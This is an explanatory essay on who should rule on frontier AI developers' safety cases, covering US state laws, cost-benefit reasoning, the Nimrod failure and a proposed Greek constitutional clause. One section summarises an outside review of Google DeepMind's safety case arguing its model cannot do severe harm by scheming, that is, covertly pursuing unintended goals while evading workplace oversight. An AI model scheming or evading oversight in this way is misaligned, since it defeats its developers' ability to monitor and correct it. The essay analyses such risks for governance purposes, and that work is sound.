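# Who should have the final say on whether a frontier AI developer's safety case is adequate

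## Safety cases and what it means to have the final say

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. British nuclear engineers wrote the first formal ones in the 1960s. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, have begun to adopt the practice. Someone has to decide whether a developer's safety case is adequate, and people disagree about who that should be.

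In the United States, the disagreement has reached legislators. Three federal bills, one still a discussion draft, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). California may want a similar power, since the recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined a coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September asking that government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. None of these proposals is law yet. Under the statutes enacted in California, New York and Illinois, the decision rests mostly with the company that built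 the model.

### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. The arguments explain why the system meets those objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. The reader is supposed to assume the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Test results or a checklist of good practice are therefore not a safety case on their own, because someone still has to explain why the results show that the risk is acceptable.

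Their example is a language model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries. It consults experts about which capabilities would be dangerous, then presents tests in which the model falls short of each one. It adds a report from outside red-teamers (people who probe a model for dangerous behaviour) and a forecast of how far users might improve the model after release. The safety case's scope leaves a margin for about a year of such improvements, and the developer has to write a new case when that margin runs out.

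Buhl and colleagues do not claim that this sketch would be good enough for a real model, but it shows where people might disagree. A reader could accept every test result and still think that one in ten million is the wrong number.

A safety case also differs from a safety framework, which AI companies already publish. A framework is a standing policy for all of a developer's frontier models. It lists the capabilities that would worry the company and the precautions the company would then take. A safety case concerns one system, and it has to justify the framework as well as show that the company followed it. A company could keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model if it set its danger thresholds badly. The three state laws require frameworks.

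### Where the practice came from

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries long treated safety as a matter of following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a firm could obey every rule without thinking through whether its whole plant was safe, and safety cases spread as the alternative. Britain's offshore oil operators had to write them after the Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The practice also reached rail and aviation, and more recently hospitals, high-rise buildings and self-driving cars.

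The change gave more discretion to whoever receives the safety case, because they have to judge whether an argument is convincing instead of checking a valve against a rule.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, partly because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare. Most practitioners think safety cases are effective, while critics say they give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review. Safety engineers call this failure "paper safety", meaning that someone produces the document to justify a decision already made.

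Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers are heading that way. In aerospace or nuclear power, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the operator retires the system. Most of the AI safety cases they surveyed are arguments, made after training, that testers found nothing bad enough to stop a release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering choices made throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only one step in the argument. If they are right, choosing who decides is only part of the problem. A regulator or court that first sees the case just before release can approve or reject it, but by then the decisions that made the model safe or unsafe are months old.

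### Writing, reviewing, deciding and hearing a challenge

Arguments about who should "judge" AI safety often run together four different jobs.

The developer writes the case, since it knows the system best and holds the data. A reviewer then looks for gaps in the argument and weak evidence. The reviewer might be a separate team inside the company or an independent evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that examines models and safety practices, often for a fee from the developer. Next, someone decides whether the case is adequate, meaning that it meets the required standard. In a company without outside supervision, the board or senior management usually decides, and in a licensed industry a regulator does. Buhl and colleagues describe these three stages and note that one body, such as a regulator, sometimes both reviews and decides. If someone thinks the decision was wrong and challenges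 it, a court or specialist tribunal usually hears the challenge.

Final authority belongs to the last body in this sequence that can ordinarily reverse the others' decisions. Suppose an independent evaluator tells a company's board that a model is too dangerous to release, and the board releases it anyway. If nobody outside the company can overturn that decision, the board has final authority, and the evaluator has only influence, though perhaps a lot of it.

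If a regulator, rather than the board, judges the safety case and a court hears appeals, whether the court has the final say depends on what it may examine. A court that can review only whether the regulator followed the right procedure has the final say on procedure, while the regulator keeps the final say on whether the model is safe enough.

A court's final say also depends on whether anyone brings it a case, because judges do not seek out disputes, even if a constitution gives them sweeping power over dangerous technology. If the law lets nobody sue, or lets only one official sue and that official never does, the court decides nothing, and whoever made the original decision has the final say in practice. An AI bill's rules on who can bring a case therefore matter as well as its rules on who would hear it.

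### The legal terms

A safety duty is a legal obligation to keep the risk from an AI system below a stated level, or to show that the risk is below that level. A statute that banned the release of any model with more than a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people would create one. A vaguer ban on "unreasonable" risk would also create one, but it would leave much more for whoever applied it to decide.

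A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by a simple majority. Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than that, for instance by putting it in a constitution that only a two-thirds vote can amend. Supporters of an entrenched safety duty like that it would bind later legislatures that no longer wanted it, which is also opponents' main complaint.

Courts could then become involved in two ways. The first is review of legislation. For example, a legislature might exempt military models from the entrenched duty, and a citizens' group might ask a court to rule that the exemption is unconstitutional. The second is review of a decision. Here, a regulator might accept one company's safety case for one model, and the same group might go to court claiming that the evidence was too thin. Most objections to review of legislation concern democracy, because it sets judges against elected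 lawmakers, while doubts about review of a decision are mostly about whether judges are competent to assess the work of specialists.

A court's standard of review is how closely it examines someone else's decision. At one extreme, called *de novo* review, the court reads the safety case itself and decides afresh, giving the regulator's opinion no weight. At the other, it defers heavily, accepting the regulator's judgement unless it was plainly irrational. A right of appeal can fall almost anywhere between these extremes, so the words "courts may review" leave it largely unclear who has final authority.

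Legitimacy is the property of a decision-maker that gives people who disagree with its decision a reason to accept it anyway. It matters here because either decision will aggrieve someone, whether a company that may not release a product it spent billions on or members of the public who must live with a risk they never agreed to. Legitimacy can come from elections, expertise, independence from the parties or a fair hearing, and the candidates for the final say have these to different degrees.

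### Who decides under the three state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with laws that share its core provisions. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their main duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

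| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed July 2026; framework and audit duties start in January 2028 |
| Who judges whether precautions are adequate | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, on compliance |
| State approval of a model's safety before release | No | No | No |
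| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer goes about "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model. The statute thus presents the adequacy decision as the company's. The developer also defines its own danger thresholds and may publish its summary of the risks on the day of release. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, but developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. None of the three laws requires a safety case as such.

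New York came closer to a real safety duty. The bill that passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A court enforcing that ban would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and that in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not contain the ban. An ordinary majority created the duty and another removed it before it took effect, the kind of reversal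 that advocates of entrenchment want to prevent.

The amended act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules and demand further reports. Developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they operate in the state. But the statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, so the office makes no judgement about safety when it accepts one.

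Illinois added the yearly audit, which is the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and disclosures, meaning whether it wrote a framework and followed it. An auditor could therefore find that a developer complied even if the auditor thought the framework was reckless. The auditor also can't stop a release after finding that the developer did not comply.

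Under these laws, no state official decides whether a safety case is adequate, so judges have no such decision to review. A dispute can reach the courts only as a suit for penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can sue over a missing document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement or a company's failure to follow its own framework, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue for violations. An earlier version of the Illinois law, the bill as engrossed by the General Assembly, also left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

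A court might still review adequacy indirectly. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company declared a model safe on evidence that no sensible person would accept, an attorney general could argue that the declaration was unreasonable, and the judge would then have to look at the evidence. This route is narrow, and a cautious company can narrow it further by saying less. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

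The defence of this arrangement is that nobody yet knows enough to do better. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as relying on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence. The report presents this as a way for government to check companies' claims and learn what later rules should contain, and does not treat the law as final. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

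Both points are fair, but while expertise is an excellent reason for the developer to write the safety case, it is a weaker reason for the developer to rule on it, given how much money depends on the answer. Older industries that use safety cases commonly have a regulator make that ruling. California has started to build up outside reviewers, but under SB 813, a law signed in 2026, developers can choose whether to be audited at all. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that such an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sued over harm. A court would then make its own final assessment of the evidence, after the accident.

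## What someone judging a safety case has to decide

Whoever rules on a safety case gives one answer, adequate or inadequate, but has to settle four questions to reach it: how likely the system is to cause harm, how much risk is acceptable, what the law requires, and whether the developer and the reviewers did their work properly. A scientist might be the best person to settle one of these questions but a poor choice for the other three.

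Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, starts from a similar observation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She writes that certification usually depends on whether a system reduces risk to an acceptable level, but that regimes differ widely in how they decide this and what evidence they demand.

### Four questions inside one decision

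How likely a model is to cause harm is a technical question. It has a right answer, even if nobody can find it before release, and people who understand the model and its tests will usually get closer to it than others. But the best-informed people tend to work for the developer. Kelly (2011), in slides on safety cases, calls this a "knowledge imbalance" between developers and regulators.

How much risk is acceptable is a value judgement. A biologist may know better than anyone how far a model could help someone make a weapon, but that doesn't qualify her to say what chance of an epidemic the public should accept in return for better software. Elected bodies have a stronger claim to make this choice, and Germany's constitutional court left such a choice largely to the legislature in its 1978 Kalkar ruling on a nuclear reactor. Safety engineers also treat accepting risk as a separate step.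 Feakins and colleagues explain that some "residual" risk always remains after designers have done what they can. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. For frontier AI in the United States, the risk owner is currently the company.

What the duty requires is a legal question that depends on the legislature's wording. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a nuclear site's licence requires the operator to produce an "adequate" safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, connects these requirements by saying that the operator should explain why the risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator can stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate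 to the improvement. Somebody has to interpret that test because it contains no number, and interpreting vague legal standards is part of a judge's job.

Courts sometimes also weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it could prevent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes an American case from 1932 about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI company could likewise lose a case for skipping a cheap precaution, even if the whole industry skipped it. The 1932 court could find out the price of a radio and the value of the cargo, but nobody can look up the cost of an AI catastrophe that has not happened.

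The remaining question is whether the safety case was prepared and reviewed properly. This includes whether the developer reported the tests that went badly, whether the reviewers had enough time, whether they depended on the developer for their next contract, and whether the decision-maker read the objections. A judge or an auditor can answer most of this without knowing any machine learning, so it is the easiest question to hand to outsiders. But the answer is also the weakest evidence of whether the model is safe, because honest and careful people can follow every step and still be wrong.

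### A worked example

Suppose a law permits release only when the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm is below the benefit of release. All the figures in this example are illustrative. A new model would bring benefits worth $2 billion, and the accident that people fear would cost $1 trillion. Release is then acceptable only if

probability × $1 trillion < $2 billion,

which means a probability below 0.2%.

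Suppose two reviewers of a safety case are estimating the probability of an event that would cause $1 trillion of harm. One estimates 0.1%, an expected harm of $1 billion, and approves the release. The other estimates 0.5%, an expected harm of $5 billion, and rejects it. They may agree about every test result and differ only over how well the tests predict what happens once millions of people use the model. If the event has never occurred, tests before release are unlikely to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.5% chance. Pooling many reviewers' estimates can help if their errors are independent, but the average of these two is 0.3%, which would still lead to rejection.

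The money figures matter just as much.

| Benefit of release | Size of harm | Probability must be below | Reviewer who estimates 0.1% | Reviewer who estimates 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.2% | Approves | Rejects |
| $6 billion | $1 trillion | 0.6% | Approves | Approves |
| $2 billion | $4 trillion | 0.05% | Rejects | Rejects |

Whoever sets the first two columns can therefore decide the outcome without changing the safety evidence. A developer that forecasts its own benefits has a reason to overestimate them. The formula also lets a dollar of profit for shareholders offset a dollar of damage to other people, who might object.

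A legislature could also set a fixed ceiling, such as the one in the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which is a one in ten million chance per year of 1,000 deaths. At $10 million a life, again purely for illustration, 1,000 deaths cost $10 billion, so the cost-benefit rule would allow almost a 20% chance of those deaths in return for a $2 billion benefit. Over a single year, that is about two million times the ceiling.

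ALARP can give a different result again. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% and a safeguard costing $10 million would halve it. The cost-benefit rule allows the company to release the model without the safeguard, but ALARP would almost certainly require it, because $10 million is not grossly disproportionate to a $500 million cut in expected harm.

Sums like these break down if the worst outcome is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a release carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite, so no finite benefit could outweigh it. They think ALARP eases the problem by letting the risk owner stop when further effort becomes grossly disproportionate, but no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the problem seems to return. A legislature can avoid this problem by capping the probability of catastrophe. The legislature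 then makes the value judgement, and reviewers estimate whether a model is under the cap.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Real reviewers have more trouble with the estimate than the two in the example. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined that argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

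Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change a case's conclusion. Each reviewer first read the document alone and noted concerns. The team then worked out what the case was meant to cover, drew up its own list of ways the model could do harm, checked each step of the argument and weighed the evidence. Finally, it wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case fails.

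The reviewers had little access. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise they relied on public documents. They had no hazard analysis or description of the system around the model, and they did not know whether DeepMind had written either. They also could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on release or had produced it only as research.

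This last uncertainty affects how much blame DeepMind deserves, because the reviewers judged the document by the standard they would expect for a release decision. They praised it as unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and wrote that its gaps reflect the state of the field.

Barrett and colleagues challenged one step in DeepMind's argument, the claim that a scheming model would need to match the stealthiest humans before it could do severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary workplace oversight already stops all but the most skilled people from doing such damage. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph supporting this reasoning, which they called an intuitive analogy. They also offered two counterexamples, both accidents in which nobody concealed anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows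 computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment.

Whether those examples work is a technical question about what causes severe harm, but the answer depends on a value judgement about what counts as severe. DeepMind's safety case left that undefined, and the company had written elsewhere that the decision was "the purview of society", not its own. Barrett and colleagues answered that until society reaches a consensus, the developer has to say what scale of harm it means. They set their own threshold at $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. CrowdStrike meets that threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the threshold, so one of the two counterexamples fails by the reviewers' own definition.

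The reviewers also questioned how much the tests proved. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, which was that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They considered expressing these judgements as numbers but decided against it, because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. So after four person-months of work, a specialist team did not offer the figure that a rule like the one in the worked example requires. Under a law with a numerical limit, reviewers would have to guess unless the law specified how to turn "weak support" into a decision.

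Some of their objections required no AI expertise. DeepMind stated that the case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The company had also listed weaknesses in its argument without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Unlike outside volunteers, a regulator with legal powers could insist on seeing them.

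Barrett and colleagues argue in one of their counter-cases that tests of a finished model cannot justify release without evidence about how the company built the model and how it is run. Feakins and colleagues come to the same view by comparing published AI safety cases with established practice. They object to other researchers' suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weaker systems, since a more capable model would seem to need a more careful company. They also criticise a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. Finally, they think that dividing the safety case by stage, such as pretraining, as other researchers have proposed, would stop anyone from assessing the system as a whole.

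Feakins and colleagues' most relevant complaint for a regulator is about what counts as a hazard. Some AI researchers count only disasters with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while safety engineers normally log smaller harms too. Feakins and colleagues ask who decides whether a model that pursues the wrong goal, but has not yet hurt anyone on that scale, is a hazard. Anyone who wants a regulator to evaluate safety cases will need an answer. The paper's evidence comes mostly from research papers and templates, so companies' internal safety cases may be better or worse.

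### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases have failed in older industries too. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe inside the fuselage. The aircraft had a safety case, finished only 18 months earlier. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

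*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", although the arrangement for producing it had looked sensible on paper. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the writing, the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the case and signed it off.

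Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary, which explains how the Nimrod safety case was accepted. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left that way. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated the fatal fire risk "Tolerable".

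Many of the errors were factual, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several. According to the safety case, the compartment where the fire started had a fire detection and suppression system, and the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. In fact, the compartment had neither detection nor suppression, and crews used the pipe throughout flights. The safety case also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet was having about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. People who worked on the aircraft could have corrected much of this. But according to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

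An auditor who checked only whether the safety case had the right signatures would have found that it did. Haddon-Cave says auditors commonly make this mistake, examining the process behind a safety case and neglecting its substance. He quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that people seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Illinois's new audit of AI developers has the same gap because it covers only compliance.

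The aftermath also bears on whether lawyers can judge technical arguments. Haddon-Cave was a lawyer, and he had help from NASA, the US military and British safety regulators, among others. He thought the coroner at the inquest into the deaths had got the likely source of the fuel wrong, and had misunderstood ALARP and so recommended grounding the fleet. If he was right, the coroner made one technical mistake and one legal one. Two people are too few to generalise from, but expert help seems to have mattered a great deal. Both men also had the advantage of knowing where to look, because the aircraft had already caught fire.

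The government responded by creating a military aviation authority and changing how the ministry managed airworthiness, as UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would stop assuming safety, and to have the regulator and the armed services write them instead of industry. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry rejected risk cases, and the authority's manual still uses the term "safety cases". Moving the writing out of industry would be even harder for AI, because so much of the knowledge is held inside the companies. In 2017, Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable".

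### Confirmation bias and structured challenge

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook the rest. People who write safety cases are especially prone to it because their task is to argue that a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists it first among the problems Leveson sees in safety cases, and notes that her list closely matches Haddon-Cave's findings.

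It is unclear how far anyone can avoid confirmation bias in a safety case. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept this criticism of safety cases as credible, though they reject some others as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Ibrahim Habli and others now complain that AI developers do write theirs at the end.

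The bias could spread to whoever decides. Leveson worried that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Replying to a colleague's summary of this worry on an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the problem was so big, the engineers who certify civil aircraft did not suffer badly from it. The question is reasonable, but he offered no data with it.

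Defenders of safety cases answer that structured challenge reduces the bias. The Military Aviation Authority's manual says the health of the whole system depends on having someone who can challenge a safety case's claims and assumptions, and warns that organisations often overlook the skills this takes. Barrett and colleagues built their review around such challenge, following Leveson's advice by setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also recommend that reviewers form their own view of how harm could happen before they see the developer's analysis or hear from colleagues, so that other people's assumptions don't shape what they look for. A reviewer who had set out to show that the compartment on the Nimrod could burn would have had good reason to ask to see the fire suppression system.

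The evidence that this works is still thin. Barrett and colleagues had no comparison group, and they found some of their grounds for rejection very early, so an ordinary careful reading might have caught those too. Determined critics can find fault with almost any safety case, including one for a system that is safe enough to release, so a long list of objections is not enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The critics may also be as attached to their conclusion as the developer is to its own. That is a good reason to give the decision to someone who has neither defended nor attacked the case.

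## Writing an AI safety duty into a constitution or charter

Whoever judges a safety case needs a duty to measure it against. New York briefly had one, a ban on unreasonable risk, but it was easy to remove. A country can make such a duty harder to remove by putting it in its constitution, and a company can try something similar in its charter, the founding document that determines who controls it. Greece is considering a constitutional clause on AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI have built safety bodies into their corporate structures.

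### How entrenchment works

The most familiar device is a supermajority requirement. Germany's constitution changes only if two-thirds of each house of parliament agrees. An amendment to the US constitution needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so 13 states can block it.

Other constitutions rely on delay. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by simple majority, but it has to pass the amendment twice with a general election in between, which lets voters remove the legislators who proposed the change.

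Some countries put constitutional amendments to a referendum. In Ireland, parliament can propose an amendment by a simple majority, and voters then decide. Australia requires a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in at least four of its six states, and Australians have approved only 8 of 45 proposals. Amendment is much easier in California, where citizens can put a constitutional amendment on the ballot by collecting signatures, and a simple majority of voters can pass it. The California legislature cannot amend even an ordinary statute passed this way unless the statute allows it or voters approve the change. A single statewide vote could therefore create an AI safety duty that the legislature could not change on its own.

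A few constitutional clauses cannot be amended by any majority, such as those protecting human dignity in Germany and the parliamentary republic in Greece. Making an AI safety duty unamendable would be reckless, because nobody could correct a mistake in it without replacing the whole constitution.

### The Greek proposal

In May 2026, Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis outlined changes to dozens of articles of the country's constitution. One new provision, Article 5B, would begin "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", as translated in AP's *Greece, Birthplace of Democracy, Seeks to Put Humanity Ahead of AI* (2026). The rest of the sentence is about reducing AI's risks and using its advantages. Mitsotakis told his party's lawmakers that the revision had to take care of the world their children would live in. The government's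 lead lawmaker on the revision described the changes as a long-term guardrail.

Greece requires both a delay and a supermajority to amend its constitution. One parliament chooses the articles to revise, and the next elected parliament revises them. According to the Greek news site The Press Project, the second parliament needs only 151 of 300 votes if the first approved revising the article with at least 180, but it needs 180 if the first approved it with fewer.

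The current parliament had to vote on each provision twice. In July most provisions received between 158 and 161 votes, according to News.gr's *Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026), and the opposition parties refused to consent. For the final vote on 16 September, Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) records 161 votes for the AI clause, 95 against and 37 "present", which here meant taking no position for now. No provision reached 180, so the AI clause needs 180 votes in the next parliament, which Greeks have to elect by the summer of 2027.

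These numbers don't measure how many lawmakers dislike the clause, because the opposition parties kept a say in the text by withholding their votes. If they had helped it reach 180, the next government could have settled the wording and finished the revision with only its own 151 votes. The 161 supporters and the 37 who voted "present" add up to 198, so agreement looks possible, although the election will change who holds the seats.

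### What a Greek court could do with the clause

Any Greek court must refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the constitution. If parliament exempted AI companies from all liability for disasters, a judge could disregard the exemption after finding that it did nothing to reduce risk. A judge could also use the clause to interpret a vague statute, or to ask whether a ministry considered the risks before licensing a system.

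But the clause would not help her decide whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable, because it sets no threshold. It also mentions advantages as well as risks, so a developer could use it to challenge a strict licensing law. AP's English version, "ensuring that risks are mitigated", sounds firmer than the Greek, which has only "so that". A court inclined to defer to parliament could uphold nearly any AI law under the clause, leaving parliament with the final say in practice.

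Another proposal the governing party made in May could limit the courts further. A special court of nine judges would review some bills before they became law, at the request of the president, the cabinet or parliament. If it found a bill constitutional, that finding would bind all other courts. A government could therefore get the special court to approve a weak AI law, and later judges could not test that law against the AI clause, even if new evidence showed that the technology was more dangerous than previously thought.

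### Whom the duty binds and who can sue

Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in the Greek newspaper To Vima that a vague reference to AI in the constitution would be merely symbolic. He wanted enforceable obligations that would let people challenge decisions made with AI, make humans answer for those decisions, and have independent bodies audit the systems that governments use. These duties are sensible, but they mostly concern the state's own use of AI in areas like welfare and policing. Drafters have to decide which danger an AI clause is meant to address, because a company could train a model capable of helping to build a biological weapon without breaching any of these duties.

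The drafter also has to say who owes the duty. The grammatical subject of the Greek clause is artificial intelligence, which cannot be sued. Existing articles of the Greek constitution are clearer. In the Constitute Project's English text, *Greece's Constitution of 1975 with Amendments through 2019*, Article 5A makes easier access to electronic information "an obligation of the State". Article 9A gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data and puts an independent authority in charge of that protection.

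Constitutional duties usually fall on the state, so a citizen worried about a new model would sue the government for regulating too little, and the developer would carry on until the law changed. A duty that bound developers directly would be faster, but judges would have to apply a sentence or two of constitutional text to a company's safety case without a statute to fill in the details. Article 25 of the Greek constitution offers a partial solution by applying constitutional rights between private parties where those rights are suited to it. But the AI clause does not clearly grant anyone a right, so Article 25 may not help.

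Even a clear right may be hard to enforce. Courts in many countries hear a case only if the claimants have suffered, or are about to suffer, an injury particular to them, and an AI catastrophe that has not happened threatens everybody equally. Drafters can avoid this problem by naming someone who may sue without showing an injury, such as an ombudsman or a registered association.

The largest choice is between demanding a result, a procedure or an aim.

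| The duty sets | Example | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A result | No one may release a model with more than a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people | Whether the estimate of the risk is right |
| A procedure | No one may release a frontier model until an independent body has reviewed its safety case | Whether the review happened and the reviewer was independent |
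| An aim | The state shall promote the safe development of AI | Whether the state's efforts are so weak that they breach the duty |

A duty to achieve a result protects people best if someone can measure the result. Nobody can yet do that for frontier AI, as the outside review of DeepMind's safety case showed. A duty to follow a procedure is much easier to enforce, but following the procedure doesn't guarantee safety. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was flawed even though it had an independent adviser. A constitutional aim leaves most of the choices to elected politicians, although judges in some climate cases have based specific orders on general wording.

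### Duties that courts may not enforce

A constitution can also set an aim that courts can't enforce. Article 45 of Ireland's 1937 constitution lists principles of social policy to guide parliament and bars the courts from ruling on them. India copied the idea in its 1950 constitution. Courts can't enforce its "directive principles", but Article 37 calls them "fundamental in the governance of the country" and requires the state to apply them when it makes laws. Voters and opposition parties can still hold a government to such a principle.

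In practice, judges have used directive principles to help them recognise rights. India's Supreme Court ruled in *Unni Krishnan* (1993) that children up to the age of 14 had an enforceable right to education, reading the directive principle on free schooling together with the right to life. Parliament wrote the right into the constitution nine years later. In Ireland, a judge in *Murtagh Properties v Cleary* (1972) drew on Article 45 to recognise a right to earn a living without discrimination by sex.

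A legislature that adopts AI safety as a directive principle can't be certain that it will stay unenforceable. Campaigners who want an enforceable duty can't count on judges to create one, since India's courts took more than 40 years to do so for schooling. The Greek clause neither grants nor rules out enforcement, so judges have to decide how much it binds.

### The case for binding later majorities

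The best-known argument for entrenchment takes its central image from the philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Elster called this precommitment, which means giving up an option now because one expects to choose badly later. A legislature might expect to want to waive its AI safety rules one day because a rival country is about to release a stronger model. It could rule out that waiver before the pressure arises.

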